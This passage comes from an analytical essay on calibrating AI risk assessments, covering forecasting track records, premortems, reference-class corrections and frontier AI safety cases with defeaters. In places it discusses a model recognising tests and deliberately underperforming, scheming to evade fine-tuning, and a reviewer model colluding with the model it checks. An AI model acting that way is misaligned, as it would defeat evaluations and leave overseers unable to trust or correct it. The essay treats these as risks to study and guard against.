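Zhang and colleagues then tried a personal-assistant task with longer conversations, where the model's main error was underconfidence. It often succeeded after predicting failure, so a method that penalized only overconfidence would have missed most of its mistakes. The researchers added the method to three existing training recipes. In one of them, the strongest weighting lowered the share of predicted successes that failed to 2.5%, from 3.1% at the default setting, but only because the model had started predicting failure almost every time. Its predictions were right 84% of the time, compared with 88% at the default setting, so measuring only overconfidence would have led to the wrong choice of weighting for that recipe.

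In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained another small model to state its confidence at each step of a task, and scored that confidence against the eventual outcome. Calibration error on simulated household tasks fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss in success rate. The model mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail, and was much less able to tell a successful attempt from an unsuccessful one at the same task. A safety reviewer needs to know both that a certain kind of safeguard often fails and whether the one it is reviewing has a flaw.

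A record of past outcomes can improve estimates even without retraining the model. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the estimates draw on a bank of past attempts with known results. As the bank grew from 100 attempts to its full size, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC on one set of agent tasks rose from 0.63 to 0.81. No fault-finding instruction in Kaddour's study improved discrimination by nearly as much.

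### From coding patches to safety claims

The coding results are a poor guide to how much a safety reviewer should lower its confidence. Between 65% and 78% of the patches in Kaddour's study failed, but the reviewers predicted that most would work, so almost any reduction in confidence would have helped. If most of the safety claims a reviewer assesses are true and its estimates are already about right, the same reduction would make those estimates worse.

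The patches were also unusually easy to check. A reviewer could trace the missing catalogue identifier through a few files, and tests then showed whether the patch worked. A claim that a model won't help someone build a weapon is harder to check because it covers countless possible conversations. Looking for faults in such a claim may produce more objections like the invented requirements in Jin and Chen's study, and these are harder to dismiss when no test can refute them.

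The coding agents were also making ordinary mistakes, whereas a safety reviewer may have to consider whether a model is hiding something. A reviewer built on the same model could share its blind spots or cooperate with it. Using a different model doesn't necessarily remove overconfidence. In a small test with 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches. Both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19, and both were overconfident about both sets.

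The method of analysis carries over better than the numbers do. An AI company could collect several hundred safeguards, including some with known weaknesses, and have AI reviewers estimate whether each would withstand a month of outside testing. It could then compare how much fault-finding lowered the reviewers' confidence in safeguards that held and in those that failed, which would show whether fault-finding helps on that kind of claim. The company could also fit a recalibration curve to half of the results and test it on the other half, to see whether the more expensive reviews add anything that the curve doesn't.

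## Which way AI risk assessments err before any correction

A premortem on a safety claim raises the estimated risk, so it can improve calibration only if the assessor started out overconfident in the claim. If the assessor was already underconfident, a ten-point drop in confidence makes their calibration worse.

Organisations often try to correct bias without first finding out which way it runs. Intelligence agencies train analysts to beware of overconfidence and pay almost no attention to underconfidence. An analyst can comply without thinking any harder, by writing 70% instead of 80%. If many analysts do this, the agency replaces overconfidence with underconfidence, and policymakers learn less from its reports. Kelly and Mandel's course seems to have caused this shift on true-or-false statements.

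The evidence does not clearly show that overconfidence is common enough to make a one-way warning a safe default. Nearly all the officials surveyed in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* were too certain, but they were giving quick personal answers. Studies of the forecasts that agencies produce in their ordinary work have had mixed results, as Friedman acknowledges. Nicholas Miller examined 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation and found that the early ones were quite overconfident and the later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by American analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

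Prediction markets show the same unevenness. Le (2026) analysed 292 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket and found that biases differed by subject. Political markets were persistently underconfident, with prices too close to 50%. *The knowability of the future*, which covers about a million market contracts, found that prices matched outcomes very well overall, despite systematic biases. A good overall record can therefore hide errors on particular subjects, and a correction that suits one subject may be wrong for another.

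### Intelligence forecasts that were too cautious

The best evidence of professional underconfidence comes from Mandel and Barnes's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). They collected 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports by a Canadian intelligence unit covering the Middle East. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, and subject experts later judged whether the events had happened.

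The forecasts were very good. About 94% were on the right side of 50%, the AUROC was 0.94 and the Brier score was 0.074. Their main fault was underconfidence, with stated probabilities on average 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%.

These analysts were more underconfident on harder questions (a median of 10.6 points, compared with 4.4 on easier ones), whereas people are usually more overconfident on harder questions. They were also more underconfident about forecasts that mattered more to policymakers (7.1 points compared with 4.4), although they were about as good at telling which events would happen on those questions as on less important ones. When the stakes were high, they seem to have known as much as usual but been less willing to commit themselves.

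These analysts set high probabilities too low and low probabilities too high. The errors nearly canceled out, so their average probability was within one percentage point of the share of events that occurred, and they were not alarmist overall. A premortem would have been the wrong remedy, because imagining that an attack had happened would tend to raise the low probabilities, which were already too high, as well as the high ones.

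Mandel and Barnes instead used a formula that pushes estimates away from 50% on both sides. For a stated probability f, the adjusted probability is

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

When a is 1, the probabilities stay the same, and larger values move them further away from 50%. The best fit was 2.2, which turns 75% into 92% and 25% into 8%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes tested the formula on the same forecasts they fitted it to, but fitting a single number to 1,514 forecasts can't have exaggerated the improvement much.

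They also tried a cruder version that used only the values on the unit's own scale. It changed 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, and the gap was almost as small, at 4.6 points. Raising 90% to 100% would be a mistake for a claim about AI safety, since 100% leaves no room for the rare failure that matters most.

The study covers one unit and left out forecasts that had ambiguous outcomes or used words such as "could" instead of a number. When Mandel and Barnes gave those forecasts middling values and recalculated, the Brier score was still below 0.10.

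### Pressure on the people who sign

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, suggests that accountability might explain why analysts are most timid when it matters most. Analysts who write official reports are much more accountable to managers and policymakers for what they say than people who trade anonymously or for practice.

This is only a suggestion, and the data Mandel was discussing don't settle it. In Stastny and Lehner's study, five analysts first gave their own forecasts, then read official intelligence reports and estimated what probability each report implied. Their own forecasts had a better average Brier score (0.194) than the ones they attributed to the reports (0.252). But Mandel shows that the analysts' readings of the reports closely followed their own opinions, so the gap may reflect the difficulty of guessing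 what a report implies rather than the reports' cautious wording. Both sets of forecasts also tended to give events too high a probability, which isn't the pattern Mandel and Barnes had found.

Staff who sign risk reports at AI companies are also held accountable, but this may bias their assessments in either direction. Someone who signs a claim that a model is safe has reason to fear blame if it causes harm, which would encourage underconfidence in safety. But their company wants to release the model, and colleagues may blame them if a warning delays the launch and nothing goes wrong. An intelligence analyst can be blamed for a missed attack or a false alarm, but a product launch doesn't usually depend on the analyst's assessment.

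Mandel and Barnes think analysts may be well calibrated partly because forecasts are their main product and they don't act on the forecasts themselves. Physicians and lawyers do act on theirs, and may judge themselves by whether the patient recovers or the client wins. AI safety staff are closer to physicians in this respect, because they often build the safeguards they assess.

Nobody seems to have measured whether fear of blame or pressure to approve a release affects assessments more. An AI company could start by asking the same staff to estimate twice how likely each safety claim is to be true, once under their names and once anonymously. If the signed estimates were consistently lower, fear of blame would be the likelier influence, and a premortem would increase the distortion. If they were higher, a premortem might help offset pressure to approve the release. The company would still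 need to compare both sets with outcomes to find out which was better calibrated.

### The record on AI progress

Some forecasts about AI itself made since 2022 have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the first results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-range predictions. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have known answers.

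Four forecasting questions concerned AI performance on competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions across many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities that forecasters assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result that occurred | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
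| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups clearly underestimated AI progress, and the group with the better forecasting record underestimated it more. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which probably explains most of the errors in the table. Because the four questions are related, they show which way the forecasters were wrong but not how badly calibrated they were.

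The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The forecasters therefore didn't consistently underestimate technological progress, so a single rule couldn't correct their forecasts.

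Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on such questions.

A later survey reached people who follow AI much more closely. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Most of them were recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of a group called AI Digest. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results.

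| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
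| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were nearly right about two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They overestimated public concern. Their revenue forecasts were much too low, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, erred differently. Cotra overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where a new OpenAI model raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after the prediction. But Cotra underestimated revenue in a forecast made the same day as the benchmark predictions, expecting only about $17 billion.

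The survey's questions on risk are the most relevant to safety assessments. OpenAI then rated its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical in several categories, and respondents estimated the probability that each rating would rise during 2025. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. All three ratings rose. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could resolve the question.)

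The average Brier score of those three medians is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the CBRN miss is informative because some respondents gave their reasons. Many thought that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, which Epoch AI considers correct. But they didn't expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and such help was enough to raise the rating. Some may also have expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report an increase.

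Three quarters of these people thought there was more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Someone can be pessimistic about AI in the long run and still underestimate a specific risk in the coming year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, should eventually provide a much better record, but many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040, so only scattered results are available. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides one. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before it closed,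 the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the predicted increase had occurred with more than seven months left in the year.

In the first report from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science. A 60% forecast for something that happens isn't bad in itself, but if the 60% is spread evenly over the fifteen years, that works out to only about a 4% chance in the first year.

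Other records can't show overconfidence or underconfidence because their predictions don't include probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were near-certainties.

### Two kinds of pessimism

A person who thinks AI progress will disappoint and a person who thinks safeguards will break are both pessimists, but their pessimism has opposite effects on a risk estimate. For many harms, a model has to be capable of causing the harm and the safeguards have to fail. In simplified form,

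chance of harm = chance the model is capable × chance the safeguards fail if it is

Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail if it could. The estimated risk is 6%. (This ignores whether anyone would try.) The team then holds one of these premortems:

| What the team assumes | Chance model is capable | Chance safeguards fail | Estimated risk |
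|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| The model was a disappointment | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| The safeguards failed | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Both, in separate sessions | 10% | 60% | 6% |

A premortem on the product plan halves the estimated risk, even though everyone has been imagining failure. After both sessions the estimate is back at 6%, and an outsider who saw only that figure would conclude that the exercises had changed nothing.

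The errors so far have mostly been in the capability term. The tournament's superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four advances that all happened. If a safety team had relied on similar estimates for a dangerous capability, it would have set the capability term far too low, and doubting its safeguards, however carefully, would not have corrected the error. The closest real case is the CBRN question. The median respondent was in effect 70% confident that OpenAI's models would stay below the high-risk level, which turned out to be wrong.

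A premortem could have helped those forecasters if it had started from the right failure. Asking them to explain how a model had become able to give meaningful help to a novice by the end of 2025 would have directed their attention to the possibility they missed. Starting from a stall in AI progress would have made their estimates worse. Before the session, the facilitator should write out the safety claim in full and have people assume it is false, instead of asking them to imagine that things have gone badly.

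Forecasts of how widely people will use AI also affect risk assessments, since more users mean more chances for something to go wrong. The survey's respondents expected about half the revenue the three companies went on to earn. Revenue is only a rough proxy for use, but a team that underestimated use by the same proportion would probably also have underestimated how often people would test the safeguards.

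There is much less evidence about the safeguard term. None of the forecasts above was about whether a particular safeguard would hold, so they don't show whether people trust safeguards too much or too little. An AI company can't assume that estimates of safeguards err in the same direction as forecasts of capabilities.

### Why nobody can score the catastrophe forecasts yet

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was about 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. These forecasts can't be scored before 2100, and anyone will be able to score them then only if humanity has survived. In that case the Brier scores will be 0.0036 for the experts' median and 0.0001 for the superforecasters'. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, and the difference between them would show almost nothing about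 which estimate was more reasonable in 2022.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters in this field get slow feedback on their accuracy, and that it is hard to find nearer events that could stand in for the distant ones. A rise in a benchmark score doesn't reveal much about the risk of extinction. Smaller accidents might, but people who disagree about the long-term risk may also disagree about what an accident implies. For example, they may disagree about whether a near miss proves that safeguards are weak or that they work.

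Relying on the participants who were most accurate at short range would not consistently raise or lower the tournament's estimates of long-term risk. The organisers found that correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of various catastrophic risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the others.

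This was a weak test. Few of the questions were about AI, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in skill to correlate with anything. Neither people who are worried about catastrophic risk nor those who aren't can cite the tournament as proof that better forecasters agree with them, though forecasting skill may still matter for estimating that risk.

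*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* found that accuracy declined faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage even in shorter-range forecasts. In the tournament, experts had no overall advantage over superforecasters on the short-range questions. If AI resembles world politics in this respect, which is uncertain, long-range estimates from either group deserve little weight.

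The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. These answers will add evidence about how well forecasters predict AI capabilities, but still none about how well they predict catastrophes.

### Sizing a correction from past results

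Where a record does exist, it can determine both the direction and the size of a correction. Planners of large construction projects use a method called reference-class forecasting, which works like this:

1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the new one.
2. For each, compare the original estimate with the final result.
3. Adjust the new estimate according to how those comparisons are distributed.

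Suppose a transport ministry has records of 50 railway projects, of which half overran their budgets by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 60%. If it adds 40% to the estimate for a new railway, it has about an even chance of staying within budget. Adding 60% raises the chance to about four in five. These adjustments come from past records, so planners don't have to imagine the railway failing, and their mood doesn't affect the result.

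The British Treasury's optimism-bias uplifts, such as the 66% for an unusual engineering project, are a standardised version of this idea. Analysts can check the size of an uplift against completed projects and reduce it if it proves too large, which they can't do with the drop in confidence after a premortem.

The same approach works for probabilities, and sometimes it calls for less pessimism. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks experts how likely various harmful events in American politics are, such as deadly violence over an election result. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared the experts' forecasts for 69 such events with what happened. The experts gave the events an average probability of 45%, and 22% occurred. If "this event won't happen" is treated as a safety claim, the experts were on average 55% confident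 in claims that held 78% of the time. They were already too pessimistic, so a premortem that made them more pessimistic would have worsened their calibration.

Little then estimated how often events happened at each level of forecast probability and adjusted the forecasts to match.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, adjusted | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts | 0.17 |
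| Median of all experts, adjusted | 0.10 |

The adjustment lowered a median forecast of 70% to 41% and one of 50% to 14%, but it hardly changed the highest forecasts, because most events that the experts as a group considered very likely did happen. Subtracting 20 points from every forecast would have understated some of the best warnings.

Little calculated the improvement on the same 69 events used to fit the adjustment, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated. The events all come from one country and a handful of surveys, and many depended on the same few politicians. If politics changes, the old correction may become misleading. Even so, Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) adjusts its experts' forecasts for the midterm elections to allow for their past pessimism.

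AI companies lack most of what made these corrections possible, including a large set of safety claims with stated probabilities and known outcomes. If a company gives claims 90% confidence and only 80% of them hold, it would need about 85 resolved claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, assuming the outcomes are independent. Outcomes for claims about the same model often aren't independent, because a single new attack can defeat several safeguards at once.

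Choosing the reference class is also hard. A railway built ten years ago is a fair guide to the next one, but a safeguard that held on a model two years ago may have held only because the model was too weak to do much harm even without it. Forecasting errors also change over time. Forecasters in 2022 greatly underestimated progress on benchmarks, whereas the 2025 survey was close on average, so an upward adjustment based on the 2022 errors would have overshot in 2025.

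The outcomes of AI risk assessments are also harder to observe than project costs. A project's final cost appears in its accounts, but someone who gets dangerous help from a model has reason to hide it. A company that treats every claim as true unless it knows of a failure will overstate how often its claims hold, and so set its correction too low.

For claims about capabilities and about safeguards under test, a company can overcome much of this within a year or two by recording a probability before each evaluation, sorting the results by type of claim and giving recent models more weight. For catastrophic harm, there are no comparable past cases, so any upward adjustment a company makes to its risk estimate is a judgment about how cautious to be.

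## Assuming failure in AI safety cases

In a safety case, the developer has to write out each step of its reasoning, so a reviewer can question one step without questioning the rest. When a team only lowers a single percentage, nobody can see which part of its reasoning it now doubts. Imposed pessimism could therefore be more precise in a safety case, if people direct it at the weakest steps.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the skills to cause harm. No test can establish such a broad claim directly, so the developer breaks it down into narrower ones. One branch of the argument, in simplified form, goes like this:

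1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model can't help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. The model is bad at the tasks such an attack requires, such as finding flaws in software.
4. The model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on a set of flaw-finding exercises.

Only the fourth claim describes something a tester can measure. To draw conclusions about real attacks from the exercises, the developer has to assume that the exercises are representative. Goemans and colleagues write such assumptions into the case as "side-claims", which need their own evidence.

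### Starting from the conclusion

The people who write a safety case know from the start what it is supposed to conclude. This can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. For example, a developer might choose tests that are unlikely to bring out a dangerous skill, without meaning to mislead anyone.

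Buhl and colleagues report that critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from Leveson's work, in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch a missile by accident. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

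The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. A premortem would have made them briefly set that assumption aside, though they might still have overlooked the fire hazard.

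Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence either way. Serious accidents are rare, so it is hard to show that a safety case prevented one. Practitioners' approval is weak evidence, because people who write safety cases rarely find out which of their claims were wrong.

A better reply is that the Nimrod team used the safety case format badly. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, but they keep the format and make the search for doubts part of it. They consider outside review a good defence, but say it usually happens late and only occasionally.

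### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or the evidence for it, might be wrong. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, which a low score on the flaw-finding exercises can illustrate:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. Another laboratory may have seen the model find serious flaws.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The testing software may have crashed halfway through, making the score too low.
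- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the two. The score may be accurate, but the exercises may be nothing like real attacks.

Eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Ari Klein (not the Klein who invented the premortem) set out in 2015, is a method of strengthening an argument by finding reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and dealing with them. Assurance 2.0 turns this into a procedure in which the developer first makes the positive case, then searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them, and finally decides whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Until somebody resolves a defeater or accepts it as a minor remaining doubt, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported.

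Letting any uninvestigated doubt block a safety argument is a strict form of imposed pessimism, but it doesn't work by lowering a probability estimate. The doubt blocks the argument whether it has a 2% or a 60% chance of being right, so the developer has a reason to investigate it instead of just subtracting a few points from their confidence in the argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether each piece of evidence can distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is

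weight = (P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

where P(e|c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|not c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a weight of zero, however reassuring it looks. They generally advise against putting exact numbers into the formula, and recommend thinking in terms such as "low" and "high".

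The closest equivalent to a premortem in AI safety cases is the "countercase", in which a separate team argues that the top-level claim is false. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed, so this team has an easier job than the developer. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a fully independent team may also raise irrelevant objections.

Haddon-Cave proposed something similar in name, the "risk case". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to a proposal that AI reviewers read risk cases alongside safety cases. They point out that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. But the ministry's rejection of a replacement isn't much evidence against supplementing a safety case with an opposing argument.

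Barrett and colleagues recommend premortems by name, as one aid for a developer's internal review sessions. In their version, participants ask what the most likely reason would be if the safety case failed, whereas in Klein's, the leader announces that failure has already happened. If premortems work because participants treat failure as certain, the milder wording may lose some of the benefit.

After the internal sessions, Barrett and colleagues would bring in challengers from elsewhere in the company and then outsiders. They expect the challengers' bias towards finding fault to cancel out the developer's bias, or at least correct much of it, as with opposing lawyers in court. This could plausibly help find defeaters, since each side has a reason to look where the other doesn't. It is less convincing for probabilities. Courts have a judge who works for neither side to weigh the lawyers'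 arguments. If the developer says 95% and the challenger says 40%, there is no reason to assume the midpoint is right.

### A cyber claim that proved false

Suppose a developer claims that its new model, which is much weaker than today's strongest models, cannot give meaningful help with cyberattacks. The example uses a weaker model because this claim is no longer true of some of the strongest ones. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

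Before testing, the team gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. The model then scores below the apprentice baseline. The team assumes that a model without the ability would always get a low score, and that a model with the ability would get one 10% of the time. If m is the chance that a capable model would score low, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + m)

With m at 10%, confidence is 91%.

The team now holds a premortem. The facilitator announces that criminals have used the model to break into several hospitals within six months of its release, so the claim was false. The team gives four explanations. The testers may have failed to draw out the model's full abilities (weak elicitation), or the exercises may not have covered the kind of help the criminals needed. The model may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly. Or someone may have built tools after the release that gave the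 model new abilities.

The table shows how each doubt would affect the estimate if the team left it unresolved. All the inputs are invented.

| Defeater | Evidence that would address it | Revised assumption | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | m = 10% | 91% |
| Weak elicitation | New scores after fine-tuning the model on attack data and allowing many attempts | m = 30% | 77% |
| Unrepresentative tasks | Trials in which novices attempt realistic attacks with and without the model | m = 25% | 80% |
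| Deliberate underperformance | Attempts to train out any hidden ability, and checks for signs that the model recognises tests | m = 15% | 87% |
| Later tools | Repeat tests with new tools, and an expiry date for the claim | 10% chance that the claim becomes false within six months | 82% |
| All four | All of the above | m = 50%, plus the 10% chance from later tools | 60% |

Weak elicitation, poor tasks and deliberate underperformance all make a low test score less informative. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, the weight of the test falls from 0.82 to 0.33. The score may also be a good guide to the model on the day of the test but not six months later, when new tools are available. More testing before release can't solve this problem. Buhl and colleagues suggest allowing for a year of expected improvements in tools and prompting, and writing a new safety case once improvements exceed that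 allowance.

If the team fine-tunes the model, gives it many more attempts and still gets a low score, the team can remove weak elicitation from the list. This lowers m from 50% to 30% and raises confidence from 60% to 69%. If the new score is above the baseline, the team should withdraw the argument, since it depends on a low score.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should only restore the original confidence or raise it further. In this example, the answer depends on what the original estimate included. If the team had overlooked all four doubts, resolving them restores the original confidence of 91%. But if the original 10% had already included four percentage points for weak elicitation, ruling that out would reduce m to 6% and raise confidence to 94%.

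The same four explanations would fit almost any model that scored low on a cyber test, so listing them can't improve discrimination. Evaluators need the follow-up tests to tell safe models from dangerous ones.

To estimate m, the team needs a record of models that turned out to be capable, showing how many scored low at first. If three out of ten did, 30% would be a reasonable starting point.

### Why the numbers are hard to justify

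Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for part of Goemans's template. The template relies on monitoring after release to catch new kinds of cyberattack, since nobody can test for attacks that nobody has thought of. So they examined the claim that a developer could detect such an attack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer would have one day to spot the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

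This small part of the case has seven elements, including its side-claims. Barrett and colleagues gave them illustrative probabilities from 60% to 90% and combined them using two methods from Assurance 2.0. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes the elements are independent, gives 17%. The other method adds up the doubts (an element with 60% confidence has 40% doubt) and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts total 150%, so confidence is zero.

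Neither result is very informative, because the seven probabilities are compatible with any overall confidence from 0% to 60%. The sum of doubts gives the lower limit. The upper limit is the probability of the weakest element, and it would be correct if the other elements held whenever that one did. Some dependence between the elements is likely, because the same staff and budget may support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown.

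To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every element. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in judgements such as whether executives would shut down a model at great cost to the company. A full safety case has many more elements, and even 95% might be too low for a severe risk.

Imposed pessimism compounds in an argument like this. If a cautious reviewer takes five percentage points off each 99.3%, the product falls from 95% to 66%. More thorough cases lose more because each additional claim brings its own deduction. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the result by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective. A cautious reviewer should probably make one deduction from the overall estimate and explain it.

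Researchers doubted numerical methods well before AI developers took up safety cases. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples in 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety cases and showed that all 12 methods could give implausible results. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one positively. They conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, that the figures are most useful for comparing versions of an argument or seeing where more work would help. Producing the figures can also improve the case, even if the final figure shouldn't be trusted.

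### Fifty artificial experts

Barrett and colleagues estimated the probabilities of the individual elements with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise. In place of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now far behind the best, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The rounds stopped once the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had stayed consistent.

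Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than Metaculus's human forecasters, who had more recent information. Barrett and colleagues attribute its better score to less extreme probabilities, so the panel may only have hedged more. The result doesn't establish that it was better at predicting which events would happen.

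They then asked the panel how likely each of the eight defeaters in Goemans's template was to hold up.

| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data makes the tests too weak | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay secret | 69% |
| Combined scores hide real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
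| Developers can't see later enhancements | 62% |
| The model schemes and evades fine-tuning | 19% |

Over ten repetitions, the estimates varied by only about four to seven points. Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because an outside reviewer can reproduce the result. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and repeating the exercise can't reveal them. Nobody has checked these estimates against outcomes. Except for the one for scheming, the estimates are also so close together that they are little help in identifying the most urgent problem.

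If the eight estimates were right and the defeaters were independent, the chance that no defeater held would be less than 1 in 3,000. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to fix most of the problems before relying on such a case, so the figures describe an unfinished template rather than a real system.

### Which doubt to investigate first

A premortem can produce dozens of defeaters, and a safety team can't investigate them all at once. Barrett and colleagues would start with those that challenge the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the biggest changes to the system or the case. They rank the rest by a score:

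priority = (probability + impact) / effort

Probability is the chance that the defeater holds, and impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the team ruled it out. Effort is a relative rating between 0 and 1. (Each term can also have a weight, which they set to 1 in their example.)

They compared two doubts about the seven-day claim: that new kinds of attack can go undetected for weeks, and that executives under pressure would ignore the shutdown plan.

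| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go undetected | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
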